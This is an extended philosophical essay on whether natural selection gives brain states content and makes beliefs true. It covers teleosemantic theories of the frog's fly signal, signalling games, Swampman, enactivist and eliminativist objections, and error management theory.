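Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows that the two approaches can give the same brain state very different meanings. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. A theory of use implies that the state means there are no snorf in that direction, while Neander's theory implies that it means "red". Pietroski thinks it plainly means "red", since the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf if they saw one. Millikan accepts that the state means there are no snorf, odd as that is. She asks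 how a tortoise could see something as food if states can represent only what causes them, given that nourishment is invisible.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suggests that the two sides are partly explaining different things. The features that affect a toad's eye explain how it picks out prey but, according to Shea, not why it does badly in a place full of small dark moving things that are not flies. Neander could answer that such a toad sees these things correctly and goes hungry because they are not food. That answer explains the hunger, but it means that the toad is not mistaken about anything.

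### Three readings of the frog's signal

The table applies three proposed meanings of a brain state to the same frog. The beetle is small, dark and moving, and good to eat. The last column covers frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region. These frogs will snap even at an experimenter's hand.

| If the signal means | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a hand |
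|---|---|---|---|
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | error |
| "fly" | error | error | error |
| "frog food" | error | correct | error |

Neander holds that the frog's brain state means "small dark moving thing", and Millikan that it means "frog food". Artiga, among others, favours something like "fly", arguing that being a fly explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nourishment so often go together. All three readings allow for error, so the fact that frogs can make mistakes does not help us choose between them.

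How reliable the frog is depends heavily on what we take its signal to mean. Suppose three out of four snaps by the imaginary frog with the crude detector were at drifting seeds, which are small and dark. If the signal means "frog food", those snaps were mistakes, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal was true every time. The frog has the same meals and the same offspring either way. So we cannot say whether selection makes animals' perceptions mostly true until we have said what those perceptions represent.

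Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle what a brain state means. Suppose that in a frog's pond the flies, and only the flies, are small dark moving things. Then frogs that snap at flies also snap at small dark moving things, and both descriptions of the habit explain equally well why frogs have it. We can say that the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things. But if the detector's content depends on which description we prefer, then we have supplied that content, rather than natural selection.

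A related difficulty arises even when the properties do not always occur together. Neander's example is a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes climb higher to richer pasture and become healthier. Each of these effects helped the trait to spread, so each could arguably be called its function. The frog's system also has a chain of effects, from responding to a dark speck to catching it, digesting it and leaving offspring.

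Neander replies to Fodor that the frog's eye was never sensitive to nourishment, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. Millikan replies that the snaps fed the frog's ancestors because they caught food, and it did not matter that the food was dark. I think these answers deal with Fodor's pond, because two properties that always occur together can still play different parts in explaining what happened. They do not settle which link in the chain the brain state means, since Neander and Millikan pick different links.

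Shea accepts that some of the vagueness is real. He thinks the frog represents "something flyish", and that no fact settles whether this means a flying insect or a flying nutritious object. Either way, the signal is wrong when a pellet triggers it. He expects this vagueness in a simple system that has only one use for the signal. A person can think "that's a fly, but I wouldn't eat it", and so can use the ideas of a fly and of food separately.

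In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez raises a different worry about Millikan's reading. The reasoning that leads to "frog food" as the signal's meaning may lead further, to "something good for frogs". If every signal meant that acting on it would be good for the animal, any useful signal would automatically be true, and evolution would achieve nothing extra by producing true signals. Papineau's restriction to immediate jobs partly avoids this problem, because the tongue system's job is to bring in food, and whether the food then does the frog any good depends on other organs.

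A biologist might have good evidence about what the signal means without knowing what makes it mean that. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, distinguish these two issues and address only the evidence. They use a statistical criterion that gives a hypothesis a better score for fitting the data and a worse one for being complicated. A simple hypothesis on which an animal sometimes has false beliefs can therefore score better than a complicated one on which its beliefs are always true.

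### Functions that come from learning

No one's ancestors left more offspring because they thought about phones or quarks. If selection over generations were the only source of functions, teleosemantics would at best explain thoughts about food, mates, predators and the like.

Shea holds that an outcome can have a function because it helped ancestors leave descendants, because feedback taught an individual to produce it, or because it helped keep that individual alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Earlier tumbles kept the same bacterium alive, which partly explains why it can tumble now. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whether or not clapping helped the child's ancestors.

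On this theory, content requires more than a function. The organism must also be able to reach the outcome from different inputs and in varying conditions, and it must do so using inner states that relate to the world in a usable way, such as by varying with the position of food.

Content depends less directly on fitness if learning can also give brain states their content. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Shea says the pressing has a function because learning reinforced it, even though it does not help the rat survive and makes it less likely to leave offspring. The brain states that guide the rat to the lever could therefore have content that fitness explains only indirectly, in that selection produced an animal able to learn.

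*Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some kinds of learning are processes of selection but many are not, so a theorist can't assume that whatever people learn has a function. An infant may learn to recognise an aunt's face without any reward. The learned state may still have a function, because a product can derive one from the mechanism that made it. If infants have a mechanism for tracking people by their faces, the state it forms in response to the aunt has the function of tracking her. But Shea points out that a very general mechanism gives less definite results. The function of simple association, for instance, is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how people think about democracy or quarks.

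### A signal that starts with no meaning

A model called a signalling game shows how selection could give a success condition to a signal that had none. The philosopher David Lewis described such games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms and others later studied how they evolve. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who has not observed that state, then chooses an act. The sender and receiver can be two animals or, as Martínez notes, two parts of one animal, such as its visual and motor systems.

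Suppose one monkey can see whether an eagle or a leopard is coming, and each is equally likely. It can make call A or call B. Another monkey hears the call and either hides under a bush, which works against eagles, or climbs a tree, which works against leopards. Both monkeys gain 1 if the hearer does the right thing and 0 if not.

| | Hearer hides | Hearer climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 1 | 0 |
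| Leopard | 0 | 1 |

Monkeys born with convention 1 call A for eagles and B for leopards, and they hide when they hear A and climb when they hear B. Monkeys born with convention 2 use the calls the other way round. Two monkeys with the same convention always score 1, and two with different conventions always score 0. (If callers make the same call for everything, or hearers ignore the calls, they score one half on average.)

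Let x be the share of monkeys with convention 1, and let them meet at random. Their average payoff is x, and the average payoff of the others is 1 − x. If monkeys leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the share with convention 1 in the next generation is

x² ÷ (x² + (1 − x)²)

If 60% start with convention 1, its share rises to 69%, then 84%, 96% and 99.8%. If only 40% start with it, convention 2 takes over just as fast, and A becomes the call for leopards.

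The calculation uses only payoffs, but the call ends up with a condition for success. Once convention 1 has spread, hiding at the sound of A succeeds only if there is an eagle. If a caller mistakes a leopard for an eagle, the hearer hides in the wrong place and both lose. If the population had started out differently, responding to the same sound would have succeeded only if there was a leopard.

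Selection does not always produce a signal like this. Suppose nine dangers in ten are eagles, the monkeys' calls do not depend on the danger, and every monkey hides no matter which call it hears. They already score 0.9. A newcomer gains nothing by making different calls for different dangers, because nobody responds to the difference, or by responding differently to different calls, because the calls are unrelated to the danger. The population can stay like this for a long time.

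On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, call A now represents an eagle, because a system produces it, a system uses it, and a condition explains why using it paid off. But the game does not determine whether A means "eagle" or "hide!". Hearing A raises the chance that there is an eagle from one half to certainty, and it raises the chance that the hearer will hide by just as much. A could also represent anything else that hiding would protect against, since we could relabel the row in the table without changing any of the numbers. Selection on payoffs alone thus gives the call a standard it can fail to meet, but it narrows down the call's content only where the payoffs differ. Some philosophers deny that a system this simple has any content at all.

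### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined particles coming together by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman, as philosophers call the duplicate, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to talk philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his heart does not have the function of pumping blood and his brain states have no content, so he has not thought anything true even when he says "It's raining" in a downpour.

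Many people find this absurd. Millikan, who discusses a similar double, compares it to fool's gold, which has many of the marks of gold but is not gold. Her definition of function, like the definition of water as H₂O, is meant to describe what actually lies behind the things we call functions, so an imaginary case does not refute it. She adds that nothing as intricate as a human body has ever actually arisen without such a history. Her reply shows only that our intuition about Swampman could be mistaken. Shea asks why content should depend on history at all. If Swampman walked off a cliff, he would fall like anyone else, because falling depends on what he is like now, and one might suppose that thinking does too.

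Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, because his theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no such duplicates. Shea thinks this concedes too much. If Swampman's present make-up would explain his behaviour as well as history explains ours, our present make-up could explain our behaviour too, and history would have no special role in the explanation.

Shea's own argument uses two machines assembled by chance, which he calls Catcher and Misser. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. Each does exactly what its parts dispose it to do, which gives us no reason to say that Catcher succeeds and Misser fails. Suppose a further accident makes Catcher behave like Misser. Without a history, nothing settles whether it has begun to fail at catching or to succeed at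 missing. But if catching things has already helped to keep it going, or feedback has shaped its reach, we can say that it is now failing. So a duplicate would have no contents at first but would soon acquire some.

This is a good argument about simple systems, where it is hard to see what else could make an outcome a success, but it doesn't cover Davidson's Swampman. Shea limits his theory to states below the level of conscious belief, and he allows that a duplicate human being might have real thoughts from the start. Consciousness raises a further difficulty. If Swampman has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of selection-based theories deny that exact duplicates must share their conscious experiences, and others deny that conscious experience always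 has content.

One could also give up the appeal to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart and brain would have functions as soon as he came into existence. Shea points out that such proposals allow far too many functions, because almost anything would help in some circumstances.

The Swampman case bears on what gives thoughts their content. If Swampman can think as soon as he appears, then content must come from something he shares with Davidson. Evolution would still explain how brains with that feature came to exist, but it would not give their states their meaning. The case does not show that our thoughts lack content, because human brains do have a history. Whether Swampman could know anything is a separate question about justification.

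### Is it the function of belief to be true?

Sullivan-Bissett (2014), in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, argues that selection favoured the mechanisms that produce human beliefs for producing true ones, so that this is one of their proper functions. Teleosemantics uses functions to explain what a belief is about, but Sullivan-Bissett uses them to explain why belief seems tied to truth. For example, a person who wonders whether to believe that it is raining immediately turns to the question of whether it is raining. And, as Williams noted, people cannot simply decide to believe something.

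Velleman would explain these facts by saying that belief aims at truth. Sullivan-Bissett objects that people can weigh one aim against another. Someone who aims to get fit may skip a run to finish some work, but nobody can weigh the truth of a belief against the reward for holding it and then believe accordingly. She concludes that the link to truth comes from the biology of the mechanisms that produce beliefs, not from anything the believer is trying to do. On her view, a state is a belief because of how it works with desires to produce action, so creatures with a different evolutionary history could have beliefs with no such link to truth.

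Some of the objections she answers concern functions in general. One is that the historical account leaves no room for malfunction. If hearts are by definition things that do what selection favoured hearts for, then something that cannot pump is not a heart, and so is not a faulty one. She replies by adding a requirement of structure. A diseased heart still has the structure that makes it a heart, so it can fail to do what hearts are for. She uses the same requirement to answer the charge that the account is circular when it sorts things into kinds by function.

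She also considers the objections that true beliefs do not always help an organism and that producing them may not be the best strategy available. Neither is enough to rule out producing true beliefs as a function. As Papineau observes, very few sperm fertilise an egg, yet fertilising eggs is what sperm are for. Another objection is that a link between belief and truth could not depend on accidents of biology. She thinks philosophers who believe this have mistaken a fact about some believers for a fact about all belief.

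How much we learn from her claim depends on where beliefs get their content. On Papineau's theory, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which acting on the belief serves its function, so it is hardly surprising if belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing true beliefs. If content comes from somewhere else, we need separate evidence that our ancestors' beliefs helped them because the beliefs were true.

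Sullivan-Bissett gives the mechanisms a second function, which is to produce beliefs that help the believer function well, whether or not those beliefs are true. Her main example is the conviction that everyone ought to believe what is true, whatever their purposes. She argues that this conviction is false and that we have it because it is useful.

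## Could a brain be well adapted without any true or false thoughts?

If Millikan and Papineau are right, the history that made frogs good at catching flies also gave them signals that can be true or false. But someone could accept that history and doubt that it gave frogs such signals. To catch a fly, a frog needs a nervous system that changes with the fly's position and moves the tongue accordingly. It is less clear that anything in the frog must also represent the fly as being there.

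### Aiming at a fly without describing it

In *Evolving Enactivism*, the philosophers Hutto and Myin argue that simple animals get by without mental content. Enactivists hold that minds consist mainly in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, not in an inner picture of them. On Hutto and Myin's version, a frog is directed at flies because its ancestors did well by responding to them, but it does not represent flies as being one way or another. They call this directedness without content "Ur-intentionality". A frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to catch food, much as a diseased heart fails to pump, but neither failure involves anything false.

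Their argument against teleosemantics, which they call the hard problem of content, goes roughly like this:

1. A state has content only if it represents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or accurate, or fail to be.
2. To explain content by natural selection, we can appeal only to how inner states vary with outer ones, to similarities of structure between them, and to biological functions.
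3. Variation and similarity are common in nature and set no standard that a state could fail to meet.
4. Functions do set a standard, but it applies to what an organism does and not to whether anything is true.
5. So natural selection does not give states content, and any content there is must have another source.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that philosophers solved this problem decades ago and that no current theory treats variation alone as content. He points out that on Dretske's theory, an indicator's function is always to indicate that a particular thing has a particular feature, and he thinks this is enough for a truth condition.

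Hutto and Myin do want something more. They say, in the philosopher Huw Price's words, that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves", which frogs obviously do not do. This seems stricter than their first premise, which requires only that a state can be accurate or inaccurate. A creature might be in such a state without any idea of a standard, so they need some other reason to deny that the frog's signal has content.

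### Does content explain anything?

Their other reason is that we can explain what simple animals do without mentioning content. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, commenting on a post by Hutto and Myin, offered birdsong as a counterexample. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then not sing for months. Its first attempts are terrible, but they gradually come to match the adult's song. If the bird goes deaf in the meantime, it never learns to sing correctly. Thomson said the bird must be comparing its own singing with a stored representation of the adult's.

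Myin answered that hearing the adult changes the connections in the young bird's brain, and these changes later affect how it learns to sing. The changes are specific to one song, but in his view they do not specify that song. This account of the causes may well be correct, but it does not show that the changes have no content. One could also describe a tourist using a street map entirely in terms of light, nerve cells and legs, even though the map has content. We need to know whether attributing content to the changes explains something that the list of causes leaves out.

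Suppose a noisy lorry drives past during the lesson and the young bird stores a slightly wrong version of the song. Months later it sings exactly what it stored. It seems informative to say that the bird remembered the song inaccurately and then learned to sing its inaccurate version perfectly. Hutto and Myin could compare the stored song to a print from a worn rubber stamp, which differs from the original design but isn't about it. However, the bird uses the stored song to correct its own singing, and a print does nothing like this.

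Shea's defence of content relies on this kind of case. He holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. In a reply to critics, he gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world. Miłkowski similarly argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that we cannot explain how anyone learns from mistakes without supposing that they misrepresented something.

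The defence is stronger for songbirds than for frogs. If a frog's signal only triggers a snap, saying that the signal misrepresented the pellet adds little to saying that the pellet triggered it. Hutto and Myin may therefore be right about some simple animals but wrong about others that also lack language. Coelho Mollo (2015) suggests in *Being Clear on Content* that there may be states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires.

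### How could language create content?

Hutto and Myin accept that people have true and false thoughts. Their earlier book *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013) reserves content for "enculturated, scaffolded minds", which develop through shared practices, above all language. One objection is that taking part in a practice already requires thought. If all thought is directed at things, and being directed at something always involves content, then content must have existed before the practices that supposedly created it. Hutto and Myin reply that the first speakers needed only Ur-intentionality, a way of being directed at things without content.

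Hutto and Myin still have to explain how content then appeared. Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard, since nobody has a complete theory of what makes sentences true in any natural language. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages in 1933 but stressed that his definition did not work for natural ones. People can easily say what would make a simple English sentence true, and vision scientists can do much the same for simple percepts. If Hutto and Myin take truth conditions for granted for sentences, Miłkowski sees no reason why they shouldn't do so for percepts.

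Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for people who try to solve it with too few resources. They draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. But these sciences would have to explain how a group gets from conforming to being right. Suppose that early humans all make the same sound when they see certain animals, and scold children who do otherwise. This creates a standard only for fitting in. If everyone calls whales fish, a child who does the same fits in but is wrong about whales. Hutto and Myin have so far given only a broad outline of how sounds came to be right or wrong about the world, as well as the same as or different from what other speakers say. A teleosemanticist could say that a sound was useful because the animal was there, but Hutto and Myin reject that explanation for a monkey's alarm call, so they would need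 to say why it works any better for a word.

They also have to explain how the two kinds of mind work together in one person. Carl Sachs, a commenter who agrees with much of their view, relayed a comparison to chessboxing, in which opponents alternate between playing chess and boxing. But a person who sees a cup and judges that it is a cup does not seem to be switching between two activities. Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word*, thinks the division is unnecessary because using language extends action rather than differing from it in kind. That would make the change more gradual, but it would not explain when sounds first became true or false.

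### Rosenberg's denial that thoughts are about anything

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, does not make an exception for language. Eliminativists about content hold that there are no beliefs or desires, because nothing in the brain is about anything. Rosenberg's argument from natural selection builds on Fodor's objection to teleosemantics:

1. Only natural selection, or a similar process such as learning by trial and error, could give brain states content.
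2. These processes act on what a state does, so they cannot favour one content over another if both fit the same occasions.
3. A state that has content has one particular content.
4. So no brain state has content.

The disjunction problem arises for human thoughts too. Suppose someone sees a currawong, an Australian bird that is easy to mistake for a crow, and seems to think that it is a crow. If this person has never had anything else to do with currawongs, their history fits "a crow or a currawong" as well as it fits "a crow", and it is unsettled which of the two they are thinking. Calling the content vague doesn't help, because "a crow or a currawong" is as definite as "a crow".

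Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, in effect rejects the third premise. He argues that a frog's signal could be indeterminate and still have content, much as it can be true or false that a man is bald even though nobody can say how many hairs he must lose to become bald. Bergman has since concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but his point about the frog does not depend on the comparison. Even if nothing settles whether the signal means "small dark moving thing", "fly" or "frog food", it is true when there is a fly and false when a brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand, and it lacks a definite truth value only in cases such as the pellet.

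Bergman also thinks that inference can make human beliefs more definite. If someone tells the birdwatcher that the bird was a currawong, the birdwatcher will say "Then I was wrong", which would make no sense if the thought had been that it was a crow or a currawong. Rosenberg could reply that this is just more behaviour, which some stranger content will also fit. Perhaps some such content always will, but each further use of the thought rules out some candidates, and a belief can be true or false while more than one remains.

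Rosenberg also appeals to neuroscience. Researchers can tell where a rat is and predict which path it will take from which cells are firing in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. He argues that these cells do everything that beliefs about location would do, using only the order and strength of their firing. Human brains contain the same types of cells, so he concludes that people have no beliefs either. This doesn't follow, because a printed sentence consists only of ink in a certain arrangement and still has a meaning. If the rat uses this activity to find its way, that seems to be evidence that the activity represents the rat's location.

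Shea presents his theory as an account of how brain states can be about things. Rosenberg treats it as a tacit admission that representations in neuroscience have no real content, because it sets aside consciousness, justification, giving reasons and sentence-like structure. But Shea set these aside to begin with simpler cases. Feser (2009) notes in *Rosenberg responds to his critics* that a state can be directed at an object without asserting anything about it. So even if the brain stores nothing like sentences, it may still store information about the world.

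People's thoughts seem to them to mean something. Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". The words sound like nonsense until the listener learns that "to dog" can mean "to follow". Then the sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Rosenberg says that only the listener's mental images have changed. But the listener can now also infer that some dogs are being followed, and it is hard to see how a change of images alone would explain that.

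### Can Rosenberg assert his own view?

If nothing has content, then the sentence "nothing has content" has none either, so it cannot be true. The philosopher Paul Boghossian made this objection in 1990, arguing that the case against thoughts having content also applies to language. Miłkowski adds that a sound argument must have true premises, so nobody could give a sound argument that nothing is true.

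Rosenberg replies that the objection relies on a notion of truth that nobody has explained. For example, the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Philosophers have worked on such paradoxes for over a century without agreeing on a solution. Some hold that "true" does not name a property, so that calling "snow is white" true just means that snow is white. Boghossian had argued that eliminativists can't use this idea, because their claim that ordinary sentences have no truth conditions requires a richer notion of truth.

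Rosenberg admits that he can't just point out that everyone has trouble with truth. He needs some way to rank theories, because he wants to say that neuroscience is better than everyday talk of beliefs and desires. He proposes the word "eurt" for whatever property explains why some theories predict so well, and "eslaf" for the property that explains why others predict badly and never improve. Scientists often name something before they know what it is, so this is a reasonable way to start. But a prediction is ordinarily a claim about what will happen, and events can't confirm a claim that has no content. Rosenberg could describe prediction as behaviour that prepares people for what comes next, but then he would have to explain how a theory differs from a useful habit.

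The objection gives us a reason to suspect that one of Rosenberg's premises is false. The claim that a state must have exactly one content is much less certain than the claim that people sometimes say true things. But the objection does not prove that brain states have content, since it does not identify a false premise.

### Why want true beliefs?

Stich (1991), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, a summary of two chapters of his 1990 book of that name, accepts that beliefs can be true or false. He imagines a genie who offers to change our minds so that we have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Most people would probably accept, but Stich argues that on reflection they would not find the offer especially tempting:

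1. Beliefs are brain states, and a belief is true if the way we ordinarily match brain states with conditions gives it a condition that holds.
2. There are many other ways to match the same brain states with conditions.
3. We have inherited our way largely through accidents of culture and history, and nothing makes it special.
4. So there is nothing valuable in itself about beliefs that are true by our matching.
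5. Some other matching would pick out beliefs that serve our goals better, so true beliefs are not the most useful ones either.

Stich's example is the belief that Thales, the ancient Greek philosopher, drank water. We ordinarily match "water" with H₂O, but we could match it with anything that is either H₂O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water. Stich would then call the belief TRUE* if Thales drank either one. To illustrate the last premise, suppose a woman's train leaves at eight, but she believes it leaves at nine. She misses the train, and it crashes. A matching on which this belief and other lucky errors counted as correct would pick out more useful beliefs than truth does.

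Selection does not seem to favour our matching, since an animal leaves the same number of offspring whichever matching we use to describe its brain. A teleosemanticist would reject the third premise, because only some matchings give the conditions that explain why the brain states exist. But Stich could ask why a person living now should care about what helped their ancestors breed.

Loewer rejects Stich's conclusion and points out how much it puts in doubt, including whether knowledge is worth having and whether scientists should look for true theories. Miščević (1991) argues that the judgment that truth is worthless undermines itself. If good things would follow from the judgment's being true, then truth matters in at least one case. The genie's offers raise the same difficulty, because someone who chooses the most useful beliefs instead of the true ones still wants to be right about which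 beliefs are most useful.

Someone who wonders whether a mushroom is poisonous wants to believe that it is if it is, and that it isn't if it isn't. People who want the truth in this way aren't usually thinking about how brain states match conditions. Even if, as Stich can say, people with slightly different concepts would care just as much about a slightly different question, that gives nobody a reason to stop caring whether the mushroom is poisonous.

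### Knowing how without knowing that

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. Many people know how to ride a bicycle but cannot say what keeps it upright. On Hutto and Myin's view, a frog could likewise know how to catch flies without knowing that a fly is in front of it, or any other fact. The frog's skill could be reliable and could sometimes fail, but no part of the skill would be true or false.

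Jason Stanley argues that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts, for example that a certain way of moving is a way to stay on a bicycle. If so, an animal without content has no know-how, however well it does. One could reply that Stanley's standard is too strict for animals, but without some limit, a thermostat would know how to heat a room. A natural limit is to require some ability to adjust when things go wrong. The songbird has this ability, while a frog that goes on snapping at pellets may not. But the songbird's behaviour also seemed the hardest to explain without content, so the animals with the best claim to know-how may be the ones that also represent facts.

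Hutto and Myin would reject this choice between mechanical reflexes and inner representations, because they hold that living things can adapt flexibly to their surroundings without either. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, also begin from skill, but they think skill doesn't follow the division between minds with content and minds without it. A chess player's skill, for example, draws on many facts about chess.

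Rosenberg thinks humans are in much the same position as the frog. On his view, nobody knows that Paris is the capital of France, because no brain state has that content. Science would be an elaborate skill in predicting and controlling things. He thinks eliminativists can still have a theory of knowledge, but it would have to judge scientists by their results and not by whether they believe the facts.

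Stich doesn't deny that we have factual knowledge, but he questions why anyone should want it. He makes the same argument about justification, since our standard for it is also one of many similar ones. We may know that Thales drank water, while people who use other standards and match beliefs with conditions differently have something very like knowledge of a slightly different fact. If Stich is right, we have no reason to prefer our version just because it is ours.

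## Does natural selection favour true beliefs or merely useful ones?

If some animals have beliefs that are true or false in the ordinary sense, selection acts on those beliefs mainly through the behaviour they produce. Whether it tends to make them true therefore depends on how much animals need true beliefs to act successfully.

### Why a belief with many uses should be true

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. He suggested the chicken could be said to believe the caterpillars are poisonous if its behaviour is useful exactly when they are. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires behind them, whatever those desires are.

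A false belief can serve one desire by luck, but it is unlikely to serve all of a person's other desires too. Suppose a woman believes there is a pond behind the hill. She goes there to drink when she is thirsty, waits there for animals when she is hunting, and keeps away when she has a small child with her. If there is a pond, all of this makes sense. If there is only a patch of juicy berries, they may still quench her thirst, but she will wait for animals that have no reason to come and keep the child away from a good meal.

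A true belief is guaranteed to be useful only if the believer's other relevant beliefs are also true. Nanay (2023) gives an example in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*: a true belief that there is a tiger ahead does not help someone who also thinks that tigers are harmless and love to be teased. He concludes that we should ask whether selection favours reliable ways of producing beliefs, rather than whether any single true belief is useful.

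Success semantics makes the link between truth and success partly a matter of definition. Boudry and Vlerick rely on a similar link, which they take from the philosopher Stephen Law. If an inner state regularly makes thirsty creatures walk five miles south, it is much more likely to mean that there is water to the south than to the north. They also answer the objection that bacteria do well without beliefs by comparing beliefs to wings. Most animals do well without wings, but a bird whose ancestors came to depend on flight needs wings that work. Similarly, once a lineage uses beliefs to direct its actions, false ones become harmful. Boudry and Vlerick claim only that such beliefs will be roughly true in situations that matter for survival, which leaves open how accurate people's beliefs are about subjects such as theology.

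Feldman notes, in a discussion of human rationality, that even if reliable ways of forming beliefs are an advantage, it does not follow that we have them. Selection can only work with the variants that arise. Roche and Sober compare false beliefs to the zebra's lack of a machine gun, which would be very useful against lions but never arose as a variant.

### When most alarms should be false

An animal hears a rustle in the grass. If there is a predator and the animal stays, it loses 100 units of fitness on average. If it runs from nothing, it loses 1. Let p be the chance that there is a predator. Staying then costs 100p on average and running costs 1 − p, so running is better whenever

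100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101

The animal should run even if the chance of a predator is only 1%. More generally, if a miss is z times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for running is a probability of 1/(1 + z). McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that this threshold falls fastest when the difference in harm is still small. It is one half when the two mistakes are equally bad, one quarter when a miss is three times as bad, and one tenth when it is nine times as bad. Behaviour can therefore be very lopsided even when the difference in harm is not extreme.

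Suppose one rustle in ten comes from a predator. The table shows what happens over 1,000 rustles. Running counts as judging that there is a predator, and staying counts as judging that there is none.

| What the animal does | Predators missed | False alarms | Fitness lost | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 0 | 900 | 900 | 10% |
| Never runs | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Follows a detector that is right nine times in ten | 10 | 90 | 1,090 | 90% |

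Of these three animals, the one that always runs does best, even though nine in ten of its alarms are false. A perfect detector would do better still. Stich used this kind of case to attack the idea that selection makes beliefs true. In a passage Nanay quotes, he wrote that "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". Daniel Dennett replied that false beliefs help only in rare circumstances. Nanay doubts this, and large differences in the harm caused by mistakes do seem common wherever animals eat one another.

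### What does the running animal believe?

The table assumes that whenever the animal runs, it believes there is a predator, but it might instead believe there is a one-in-ten chance of one. That belief is accurate, and an animal that has it and badly wants not to be eaten will run just as often. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), give the example of people who look both ways before crossing a road that they are almost certain is empty. These people believe that a car might be coming, which is true even if the road turns out to be empty.

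Christopher Stephens replied to Stich along these lines in 2001. A creature with separate beliefs and desires can be cautious because it strongly desires not to be eaten, so it need not overestimate the danger. Stephens concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in many circumstances, though not all.

The two beliefs lead to different behaviour once the stakes change. Suppose the animal hurts its leg, so that it loses 20 units instead of 1 when it runs from nothing. Running is then worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above one in six. An animal that accurately puts the chance at one in ten will stay, and lose 10 units on average. An animal that is sure there is a predator will run, and lose 18. The accurate belief is useful whether or not the animal is injured, but the false belief is useful only while running from nothing does little harm. Success semantics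 would lead us to expect this advantage for a belief with many uses.

Some animals may run at every rustle, whatever state they are in. Their behaviour gives no reason to say they believe "possible predator" rather than "predator", and on Papineau's theory the alarm would mean "predator", because running helped their ancestors only when a predator was there. Stich would then be right that most of their alarms are false. But these are also the animals we have least reason to credit with beliefs, rather than signals tied to a single response.

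McKay and Dennett add that a regularly false signal tends to lose its effect in a brain that can check it. People who put on distorting lenses make serious mistakes at first, but within a few days they adjust and get about easily. A brain that kept receiving the signal "predator" and finding no predator might likewise learn to treat the signal as a sign that a predator was possible.

Some reactions resist correction, but they may not be beliefs. A visitor who trembles on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon does not think the floor is about to give way. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the automatic, belief-like state behind such a reaction an "alief". Selection could make a person's aliefs very cautious while leaving their beliefs about the danger accurate.

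### Biased behaviour and biased belief

Error management theory is a research programme in psychology built on unequal costs of this kind. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle imagine someone who sees a long thin shape that could be a snake or a stick. The condition for jumping back has the same form as the one for the frog's detector, with the cost of missing a snake in place of the gain from a catch. If sticks are nine times as common as snakes and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the person should jump back even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like this. When the greater number of sticks is taken into account, the chance of a snake at the threshold is about 1 in 51, which is what the simpler formula gives for a cost ratio of 50.

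Haselton and Nettle use the theory to explain many human biases. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, John Neuhoff and colleagues found that people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is getting quieter. Being ready too early for something approaching is usually better than being ready too late. In other studies, men who talked with a woman rated her sexual interest in them more highly than she did, and more highly than women who watched the conversation did. Haselton and Nettle argue that a missed chance to mate reduced ancestral men's reproductive success more than a rejection did. The ratings show that men and women disagree, but to conclude that the men are mistaken, we have to assume that the women's ratings are closer to the truth.

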